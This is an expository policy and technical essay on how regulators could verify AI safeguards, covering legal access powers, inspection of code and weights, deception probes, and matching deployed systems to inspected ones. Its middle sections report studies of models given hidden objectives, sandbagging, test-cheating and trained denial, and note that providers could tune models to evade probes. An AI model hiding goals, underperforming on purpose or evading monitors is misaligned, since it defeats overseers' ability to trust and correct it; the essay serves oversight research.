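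The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, with the developers' consent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that such voluntary access yields overwhelmingly behavioural evidence. Voluntary access can sometimes reveal more than a legal order would, because a willing company's engineers will explain things that an outsider would not think to ask about. But an architecture rule needs to catch providers with something to hide, and they can refuse voluntary access.

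| Regime | See documents | Examine the system | Stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, including code and weights | Yes, including recall |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, including training data | Source code, on two conditions | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Public reports and confidential summaries | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, plus registration | No | Requires a filing first |
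| US federal testing | By agreement | By agreement | No |
| US federal bill | Yes | Yes, including code and weights | Yes, for release outside the company |
| China | Filing and self-assessment | Explanations and technical help | Yes, by suspending the service |
| UK | By agreement | By agreement | No |

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu try to measure how much more access legal demands assume than verifiers have, and they call the difference the audit gap. For each law or guideline i, Aᵢ is the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes, and Vᵢ is the level that independent verifiers can currently get. Both use a five-level scale: behavioural, outside-the-box, grey-box, white-box and "state-embedded". The audit gap is the interval from Vᵢ up to Aᵢ.

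They then give each instrument a colour. Green means Vᵢ is at least as high as Aᵢ, so verifiers have the access they need. Amber means Vᵢ is lower, but carefully controlled access could close the gap. Red means verifiers could not close the gap with the tools they now use at scale.

They apply this to 21 instruments. Seventeen were adopted or strengthened after 2019, across at least thirteen jurisdictions, and the other four, including California's vetoed SB 1047, are there for comparison. Of the seven main cases, SB 53 is red. The AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk are amber, as are South Korea's AI law, India's guidelines, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the OECD's 2019 recommendation. Singapore's testing framework rates best, at part green and part amber, because many of its requirements concern things that tests can measure.

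The coding depends heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They set Vᵢ for every instrument at the highest access that four testing organisations routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, so the colours depend on how they read each text and whether they think a gap could be closed. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They report that plausible changes to the disputed cases do not alter the overall result.

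Some of the codes also seem inconsistent with the definitions. The Council of Europe convention and the OECD recommendation assume only behavioural access, which verifiers already have, so both should be green. SB 53 and the EU obligations have the same access code but different colours. The colours probably reflect what the instruments are meant to establish, such as the absence of catastrophic capabilities, as well as the evidence they accept. That is reasonable to assess, but it differs from the measure defined. Placing documents below grey-box access on a single scale is also questionable, since Brundage and colleagues treat outside-the-box access as separate.

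The coding is therefore better evidence that the mismatch is common than of its size in any one country. It also predates the EU's new powers. Regulation 2026/1755 raises the legal level of access in the EU to white-box or beyond. But under Seth and Sankarapu's rule, only access that verifiers routinely get counts, so the EU's gap will not shrink until the Commission starts using the regulation.

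### Systems used only inside the company

Access powers are of little use if the regulator doesn't know that a system exists. Kwon and Casper examine internal deployment, the use of a system only within the company that developed it. Such systems can be riskier than released products, because staff may use versions without the usual refusals and give them access to the company's code and computers.

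It is often unclear whether the law covers AI systems that developers use only internally. The AI Act applies when a provider puts a system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But its obligations for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that purely internal models are generally outside the Act unless they are essential for providing a product or service or affect people's rights. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses.

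Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. They argue that it will cover most internal models, because companies usually connect these models to tools and other software, and a model that is part of a system in service counts as placed on the market. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives four arguments for covering internal deployment and several possible objections, including an exception for scientific research.

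The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. Kwon and Casper cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that writes most of a product's code is arguably essential for providing that product, so a court might find that it is covered even on Weil's reading.

The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use, but some duties apply only when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines that word. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban would not apply to a system that stays in the developer's custody.

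Internal systems also change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be very different, yet the company can treat each change as too minor to report. Inspecting the system's architecture in January would reveal little about the version running in March.

The hardest problem is that a regulator needs to know about a system before it can demand access, but it may have no right to the information that would reveal the system until it can show that the law applies. User complaints and researchers' tests can expose problems in products on the market, but an internal payment agent with no working check could run for years without anyone outside noticing. New York's register helps by identifying the companies, and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal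 use that both states require may give some hints. A list of the internal systems that can take consequential actions would help more, because a regulator could then choose which to inspect.

### Secrecy and supervised access

Providers have serious reasons to resist inspection. A model's weights may have cost a great deal to produce, and someone who copies them can run the model without paying for it and remove its safeguards. An outside expert who inspects the model may later work for a competitor. Knowledge of how a safeguard works is also dangerous. Seth and Sankarapu warn that the techniques used to locate the parts of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests could help an attacker disable those parts.

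These objections are better reasons to control access than to refuse it. Casper and colleagues have proposed letting auditors work on site in secure research environments. The auditors would run their tests on the provider's computers and leave with the results but no copy of the weights. There are precedents in other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, with real-time access to monitoring data.

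Seth and Sankarapu suggest a version that requires less trust, in which a verifier runs agreed tests inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps the weights sealed. They would fix the computing budget beforehand, so that the verifier can't search for secrets, and publish the outcome even if the tests don't support the provider's claim. They think this is feasible now for some tests on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that current enclaves can't run the most demanding tests on the largest models.

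A provider can also undermine an inspection if it runs the computers and watches the examiners, because it can learn their methods or quietly limit what they see. The EU's power to switch off logging addresses this, but companies also use logs to find out who copied their weights. One compromise would be to keep a complete log that only the Commission can read until the evaluation is over. The regulation seems to allow this, since it lets logging be disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

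How much secrecy should matter also depends on the safeguard. An inspector can test system A's payment check without seeing the model's weights. But if a provider claims that its safeguard lies in the model's training, as system B's provider might, an inspector needs much deeper access to assess the claim. A regulator worried about secrecy therefore has one more reason to require a separate check.

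## Inspecting code and model weights for the required safeguard

Once an inspector has access to a system, the difficulty of finding a safeguard depends mainly on whether it is ordinary code or a tendency that training has left in the model's weights. The inspector can read code, send it forbidden orders and switch it off, but has to infer a trained tendency from experiments on the model because nobody can simply read it from the weights.

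### Safeguards in code

For the payment agents, an inspection of the code could go as follows.

1. Find every route from a proposed payment to the bank. It is easiest to start from the money and work backwards. The inspector lists everything that can authorise a payment, such as a bank password, a card number or a browser that is already logged in, and then finds the code that can use each of these. Routes that rarely run are the easiest to miss, such as code that retries failed payments or a test mode that a developer forgot to remove.
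2. Confirm that every route passes through the check. Besides reading the code, the inspector can replace the check with a stand-in that rejects everything. If any money still leaves, there is a way around the check. If none does, the result covers only the routes that ran.
3. Send the check forbidden orders, as in the payment clause's test.
4. Replace the check with a stand-in that approves everything, and send the same orders again. The difference between the two runs is what the check contributes.

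| Test | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the routes to the bank | All pass through the check | They go straight from the model to the bank | All pass through the component |
| Make the check reject everything | No money leaves | There is no check to replace | No money leaves |
| Send forbidden orders | The check blocks them | The bank pays them | The component approves them |
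| Make the check approve everything | The bank now pays the forbidden orders | There is no check to replace | Nothing changes |

System C passes both tests of how its parts connect but fails both tests of what they do. For system B, the trace alone is enough. These checks require access to the separate parts, but not to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a whole system can't even tell which subsystems it has. The results also apply only to the copy the inspector examined, which may not be the copy in use.

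### Programs that no procedure can clear

An agent that can write and run its own programs could create a new route to the money after the inspector has left, so the provider needs a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out how good such a gatekeeper could be.

The simplest rule in the paper is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. A gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can approve every program that follows the rule without also approving some that break it.

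The proof uses a program that works on a puzzle and opens the safe if it finds a solution. This program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The puzzle can be any computation, which counts as solved if it finishes. A procedure that cleared all the safe programs and no others would therefore eventually identify every computation that never finishes. Running a computation eventually shows that it finishes, if it does. Doing both side by side would always settle whether a computation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all computations.

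In a more concrete example, the program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and the safe stayed closed, but that doesn't prove it will never open.

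Rules that require something to happen eventually, such as an answer to every customer, are even harder to check. A finite record can't prove compliance, because another customer may always arrive. It can't prove a violation either, because an answer may still come. A regulator who wants agents to pay valid invoices should therefore set a deadline, so that records can at least prove violations.

If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can answer every question about a program's behaviour by running it for T steps and watching. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper can't always answer much sooner, by constructing a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Any gatekeeper that answers well before the limit is wrong about that program. Limiting memory doesn't help much either. A program with only 100 bits of memory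 can be in about 10³⁰ different states, and in the worst case the gatekeeper has to follow it through nearly all of them.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of those with 24 instructions, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But when each of eight gatekeepers faced a program written to defeat it, seven were always wrong. The exception, which was always right, ran its program for the full time limit.

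Real payment software is not random, so these percentages don't carry over to it. But the contrast matters to a regulator, because running code for a while is a decent way to find honest mistakes but works poorly when a provider has deliberately hidden something.

### Finding a component and proving that it always works

Pérez-Acle advises rule-writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, so that a finite record can prove compliance. This works only partly for payments. A record can prove that the check approved the first payment before the money left, but "the check approves every payment" means the same as "no payment ever leaves without approval", which is again a "never" rule. An inspector needs only one blocked order to show that a working component exists, but showing that it always works means covering every order the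 component could ever receive.

System A's check can still pass because it is simple. It compares a few fields with the customer's records and always finishes, so an inspector can trace every path in its code and prove what it does with any order. The model beside it has no bank password, so it can be as complicated as the provider likes. So can any programs the model writes, as long as they run somewhere without the password. The proof then has to cover only the small piece of code that can move money.

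A regulator could accept only checks that inspectors can verify, even though some of the others would work. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations in this way if some checkable list contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Software called eBPF already does something similar for extensions to an operating system's core, admitting only programs that it can prove safe. This approach keeps out some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive study of tiny systems, a crude list of those with no forbidden action covered 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

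This burden is small for a payee lookup, because there is little reason to make one complicated, but it may be prohibitive for a check for invoices that look fraudulent, because the best available check is probably a trained model.

### Safeguards in the weights

Inspectors will sometimes have to examine weights, either because the check is a trained model or because the safeguard is not a separate component, as when a chatbot refuses to help with a crime. Suppose system B's model receives the approved list with each invoice, and its provider claims that the model has learned to compare the payee with the list. The inspector wants to know whether the model does this or only reacts to invoices that look suspicious.

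As the model processes an invoice, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, the inspector labels a few thousand invoices by whether the payee is approved, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. The probe is a simple classifier that computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is the learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The inspector picks a threshold score and tests the probe on new invoices. If the probe sorts them correctly, the model contains information about whether the payee is approved, but its payment decisions might not depend on that information.

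Activation patching can show whether a model's decision depends on particular internal activations. The inspector takes two invoices that differ only in the payee, one approved and one not, and saves the model's activations for both. The inspector then reruns the model on the unapproved invoice, replacing the activations at one layer with those from the approved invoice. If the model now pays, its decision depends on something in the replaced activations. Repeating the swap in other places shows where in the model that information affects the decision.

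In ablation, the inspector disables part of the model, for example by setting some activations to zero or to their average value. If the model starts paying unapproved payees but otherwise works as before, that part was probably acting as a safeguard. The result can mislead because disabling a part may damage the model generally, or another part may take over its job so that nothing changes.

A before-and-after comparison requires versions of the model from before and after the training that supposedly created the safeguard. The inspector runs both on the same invoices and looks at which activations and decisions changed. This might expose system B's training on test-like payments. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. That agent identified the subject of the training much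 more accurately than agents that only questioned the model. But the training was narrow, and narrow training leaves traces that are unusually easy to read.

Seth and Sankarapu want companies that already let outsiders test their models to allow probes, patching and before-and-after comparisons as well. These methods can distinguish some systems that behavioural tests cannot, but their results cover only the inputs the inspector tried. The inspector may find that the model consulted the list for a thousand invoices and still not know what it does with a very strange one. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), it remains an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour and not a superficial rule of thumb.

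### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues list several other things that inspectors can do with the weights. They can search for failures more efficiently by calculating how each small change to an input would shift the output, then using the results to find inputs that make the model fail. They can also disturb the activations directly, which may reveal failures that are hard to trigger from the outside. And they can train the model a little further to see whether its refusals were hiding dangerous abilities. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

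If a provider's documents show what its own tests covered, an inspector can concentrate on what they left out. Training data can also show where a problem came from. For system B, an inspector would probably learn more from a file of training examples that closely resembled the regulator's published tests than from any probe.

Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which outputs alone can't. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match. The logic is sound, but the test will rarely give such a clear result, because a model that understands what a user has written will normally represent the user's politics somewhere, whether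 or not it flatters them. Even if one classifier finds nothing, a better one might still detect the user's politics.

### Auditing experiments

Researchers have tested inspection methods by planting something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The model did not disclose this objective when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that looked for it found it.

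Seth and Sankarapu cite the result as support for inspecting models' internals, because the teams with interpretability tools (tools for studying what happens inside a model) did much better than the team without access to the data. But access to the data could account for the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The experiment is still good evidence that deep access of some kind helps.

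In another blind experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which had learned to hide their abilities in tests. After up to 160 hours of work, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

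A probe correctly identified one of the deliberately underperforming models, but probes also raised false alarms, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. Training was more useful, because a single correct demonstration of the task always restored the underperforming models to full performance. Training sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better for removing the problem than for showing which models had it. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues say, but the experiment shows that competent people with good access can get most cases wrong.

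*AuditBench* allows comparisons on a larger scale, with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny having it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI investigator questioned each model, in most set-ups with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. With no extra tool, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% and required no access to the model's internals.

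Tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the most thorough training in denial, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points, partly because their noisy output caused the investigator to follow false leads. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably benefit more from the same tools.

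Sheshadri and colleagues also found that it was easier to check a suspicion than to think of the right one. In one case, a tool's output pointed to programming problems, but the investigator never connected this to the model's hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tests. This favours architecture rules that name a particular safeguard, because an inspector can then check whether a model uses, for example, an approved payee list, instead of having to think of every hidden objective it might have.

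Companies use similar tools to assess their own models. Anthropic, for example, has measured whether Claude treats a situation as a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) notes that adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations worked better in that work than more complex methods. Outsiders usually can't repeat such assessments because they don't have the weights.

### Probes for deception

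Much recent work on probes is about deception. A deception probe can't show whether a payment check exists. System B's model isn't lying when it refuses a bad invoice, and in system C the provider, not the model, misleads the regulator. But such probes would matter for a rule against models with hidden goals, or for deciding whether to believe a model's description of itself.

The most optimistic figures come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu report that that team's probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, where guessing scores 0.5. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

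In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to repeat this work and found that the published code set the threshold differently from the original paper. The paper described a threshold that 1% of whole harmless answers would exceed, but the code used one that 1% of individual word fragments in those answers exceeded. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers the probe caught on one of the datasets fell from 96% to 73.2%. A regulator who had written the original figure into a rule would have expected the probe to miss one deceptive answer in 25 on data like this, when it actually missed more than one in four.

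Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors work on models trained to lie, rather than just told to. They trained 13 models to hide something. One used feminine forms when translating a female user's words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.50. On models told to lie, two probes and a detector based on answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the same detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65.

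An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

That overlap is hard to avoid, because researchers can only measure how well a lie detector works on lies they have already identified by other means, which leaves out the lies that are hardest to identify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks the labelled examples it needs and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own.

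The newest results are better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, with some probes taking many layers and words as input at once. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and the lowest was 0.63. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the best probe in the earlier study, although the two studies chose their test cases differently.

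This is less useful for inspection than it sounds, because full access to the model's internals added little on this task. A much simpler measure did just as well, with a median of 0.913. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared how likely it was to say no or yes. This requires the probabilities of the model's answers but not its activations.

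One model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When it denied this to a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of honest denials. When it denied the same goal to a user on the free tier, where the hidden behaviour was switched off, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. An inspector who tested only the free version would have missed the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting, and conclude that researners need to understand these shifts better before probes can support ambitious pre-deployment audits.

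### The dispute over certifying absence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models will eventually provide much stronger assurance. People now discover that a trick gets past a model's safeguards only by trying it. Amodei argues that if they could see how the model works, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

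Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. The team has given up trying to understand models completely and now prefers work that it can test on real tasks. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that neither interpretability nor anything else will guarantee that a system isn't deceptive.

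Nanda still thinks the tools are worth having. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda describes probes as simple and boring but effective, and recommends a portfolio of methods. Seth and Sankarapu likewise consider interpretability necessary for the most serious safety claims but not yet sufficient.

More than one account of a model's workings can fit the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, leaves open how much to trust an explanation when several fit. A provider and a regulator could each bring an expert with a different, plausible explanation of the same activations. A reader commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that evidence other than behaviour would convince people that a model is deceptive. That is a serious problem for a regulator, who may have to convince a court. Theoretical work also shows that even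 an inspector with full access to the weights can miss some hidden behaviour.

The sceptics seem right that current methods can't certify that a problem is absent. Their case against using these tools to decide where to look is much weaker. A flag from a probe is much more useful to the inspector than a clean result, because it is a reason to run further tests, and those tests may produce a bad payment that any judge can understand.

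### What a test with 95% accuracy would find

Even if the best published rates were right, a regulator would have to interpret the results carefully. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems break the rule, and a test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of compliant systems. It would catch 19 violators, miss one, and wrongly flag about ten of the 980 compliant systems. About a third of the 29 or so flagged systems would therefore be compliant.

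About a third of the accused providers are therefore innocent, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because compliant systems far outnumber violating ones. A clean result lowers the chance that a system breaks the rule from 2% to about 0.1%, but the final figure is so low only because violations were already rare and the test was assumed to be good.

The assumptions vary across the table. The 73.2% comes from Cooney and colleagues' correction, and the combination of 94% and 2% comes from the Bird Labs model in conversations with business customers.

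| Violators among 1,000 systems | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Violators caught | Violators missed | Innocent systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 1% | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 73.2% | 1% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 94% | 2% | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 95% | 1% | 2 | 0 | 10 |

If only two systems in 1,000 break the rule, about five in six flagged systems comply with it. A flag should therefore lead to a closer inspection that uses a different kind of evidence, not directly to a ban. A second probe trained on similar data may well flag the same compliant systems for the same reason. Sending forbidden orders straight to a payment check would clear those systems quickly.

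### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

Published rates describe how a probe did on particular examples, and it may have learned to detect something in them other than what its makers intended. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several cases in which deception probes turned out to be responding to negation or to a text's probability or style. A probe can be almost perfect on familiar data and worse than guessing on other data, because the cue it relies on can go with lying in one dataset and honesty in another.

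The standard detectors also often fail when researchers move them from one kind of lie to another, especially if nothing in the conversation reveals the lie (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). False alarms can rise sharply outside the laboratory. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, so a 1% false-alarm rate measured on ordinary requests would be far too optimistic for an app that writes stories.

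Providers also have a motive to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues trained none of their models to do this, and they regard such training as an important next step. A provider that knew which probe a regulator used could adjust its model until the probe stopped flagging it, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. The published rates would then no longer apply.

A regulator can measure its own inspectors' error rates instead of relying on rates measured elsewhere. It could have engineers build systems with sham safeguards, mix them with systems that have real ones, and give them all to inspectors who don't know which is which. If the inspectors examined 60 independent shams and caught them all, the 3/n formula would rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, though only for similar shams. Building shams takes little work when the safeguard is in code, since an engineer can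 spend a few minutes writing a payment check that approves everything. It is much harder when the safeguard is in the weights, because the engineers must train a model to lack the safeguard and then prove that the safeguard is absent.

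## Checking that the deployed system is the one inspected

Suppose inspectors trace every route to the bank in system A, send its check 30,000 forbidden orders and find nothing wrong. The provider might still be selling customers a cheaper version without the check, or one it has changed since the inspection. Even an honest provider can lose track of which version each customer has. The inspection therefore proves nothing about customers' systems until someone shows that they match the inspected copy.

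### The Huawei evaluation centre

British officials spent about ten years trying to make this connection for telecoms equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the UK government. Its staff, who held the same security clearance as intelligence officers, could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment in replicas of British operators' networks. From 2014 a board supervised the centre, with a senior UK cyber security official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

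The work took a lot of people. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the centre ended 2019 with 39 staff. It completed 42 evaluations of single products that year and four of larger installations, little more than one per employee. The target was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, which would be far too slow for an AI agent that changes every few weeks.

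Equipment runs a binary, a file that software tools produce from source code, so reading the source code was not enough. To show that the code they had read matched the installed binary, HCSEC's staff had to build the product themselves and compare the result with Huawei's release. They first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei seems to have sent the complete code from 2017 onward.

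Even then, matching was hard, which the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) blamed on Huawei's build process. The computers that built the software still held leftovers from earlier builds, some tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. HCSEC did get a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no operator could install it because it depended on other software versions they didn't have.

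By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight builds, but each match still required a special project. Meanwhile, the UK's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, which differed so much that inspectors had to analyse each one separately.

The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as it learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) still advised that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, gave "only limited assurance", and later reports repeated this. The matching problem was one reason, but poor engineering was at least as important. When Huawei fixed serious flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it also added a command that switched off a whole layer of protections. British officials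 did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, so deep access was a good way to find faults. It was much less effective for certifying what operators had installed. The board stressed that a match between source and binary gives no assurance that the software is secure or well made.

In July 2020, officials advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because US trade restrictions might prevent inspectors from giving enough assurance about them (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021). A regulator of AI agents could similarly refuse to approve any system that nobody can match to an inspected copy.

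### Slot machines

Slot machines are an easier case. In Nevada and many other places, manufacturers submit their software to the regulator's laboratory or to an approved private one. The laboratory tests the game and records a fingerprint of the approved program. Inspectors visit casinos and check that the programs in the machines match the fingerprints. This works fairly well because the programs are small, change rarely and don't differ much from one casino to the next.

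The best-known cheat was Ronald Harris, a programmer at the state regulator, the Nevada Gaming Control Board. In the early 1990s he altered slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. By most accounts, he hid the altered code in the equipment that inspectors used to check the machines, so the inspectors installed it during their checks.

Harris was caught in 1995 after an accomplice won about $100,000 at keno, a lottery-like game, in Atlantic City. Harris had worked out how the game's software generated its supposedly random numbers. He didn't need to alter the software to do this, so a fingerprint check would have found nothing wrong. The slot machine fraud exploited the checking equipment, which the regulator had no independent way to check. An AI regulator should therefore have a second organisation also compute the fingerprints, using different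 software.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

A regulator of AI agents could use several tools to connect inspected and deployed copies, and each requires it to trust something different.

| Tool | What a good result proves | What the regulator must trust | Does it cover the payment check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Whoever reads the file on the running machine | Yes, if someone hashes the check's code and settings |
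| Reproducible build | A binary came from the inspected source code | The tools that built it | Yes, if the check is ordinary code |
| Attestation | A machine started with approved software | The chip's maker and the secrecy of the chip's keys | Yes, if the check runs in the protected area |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated model produced a given output | The cryptography and the program that verifies the proof | Current systems cover the model only |
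| Statistical test | Outputs resemble those of the declared model | That the provider treats testers like customers | No |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file using a standard formula. Changing one digit of one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash under a modern formula. The calculation takes minutes even for a very large model, and the hash doesn't reveal the file's contents. But a provider could send the regulator the approved hash while running something else, so someone the regulator trusts has to calculate the hash on the machine in use.

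A hash of system A's weights would stay the same if the provider deleted the payment check, so the regulator needs hashes of the check's code, its settings and the permissions that control access to the bank.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same binary. HCSEC had to establish this after Huawei had already built its products, which is probably the hardest way to do it. A rule could require reproducible builds from the start, and only for the check's code, which would be far less work than rebuilding a base station's software.

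If inspectors have examined a model's weights, they can confirm that the deployed weights are the same by comparing hashes. They don't need to repeat the training, which would be expensive for a large model and might not produce exactly the same weights. But a rule about what training rewarded would also require evidence that the inspected training code produced those weights.

### Attestation from secure hardware

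Attestation guards against a provider reporting one hash and running another program. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The process has four steps.

1. The chip hashes the software as it loads into the protected area.
2. The verifier sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
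4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the result as evidence that the machine launched with approved software. If that software can later download and run new code, the result is only weak evidence of what is running an hour after launch. The approved software must therefore be unable to do this.

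The performance loss from confidential computing is now low. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same AI workloads with and without this protection on Nvidia's B200 chips. Protection reduced output by less than 1% on one chip, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%, and with badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described Nvidia's protection as limited to one chip at a time. Asad and Grunseid used a single machine and did not measure traffic between machines.

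They also assumed the security worked and measured only its overhead. This is a significant gap for a regulator because a dishonest provider has physical possession of its own machines. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected server chips by tapping the connection to the memory, and anyone with such a key can forge reports.

Customers mostly can't get attestation yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major vendors offered it through the interfaces that customers use to query models. It estimated that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

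For payment agents, a regulator may not need to wait, because only the check has to run in a protected area. The check could create a signing key that never leaves that area. The bank would verify the attestation once, link the key to the customer's account and refuse any order without a matching signature. The agent's model could then run on any hardware, and the provider could replace the model without telling the bank. System C's component could get a key too, but its hash wouldn't be on the approved list.

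Attestation doesn't cover the customer's records, so someone who could add a false delivery to them could still get a false payment approved.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

Some rules concern the model itself, such as one requiring a chatbot to use weights that inspectors have examined. A provider can now prove cryptographically that a reply came from particular weights. It first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and binds the provider to one set of weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that running those weights on the prompt gives that reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

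The inspector has to confirm that the commitment matches the weights they examined. Otherwise the provider could commit to a different model and prove that its replies came from that model.

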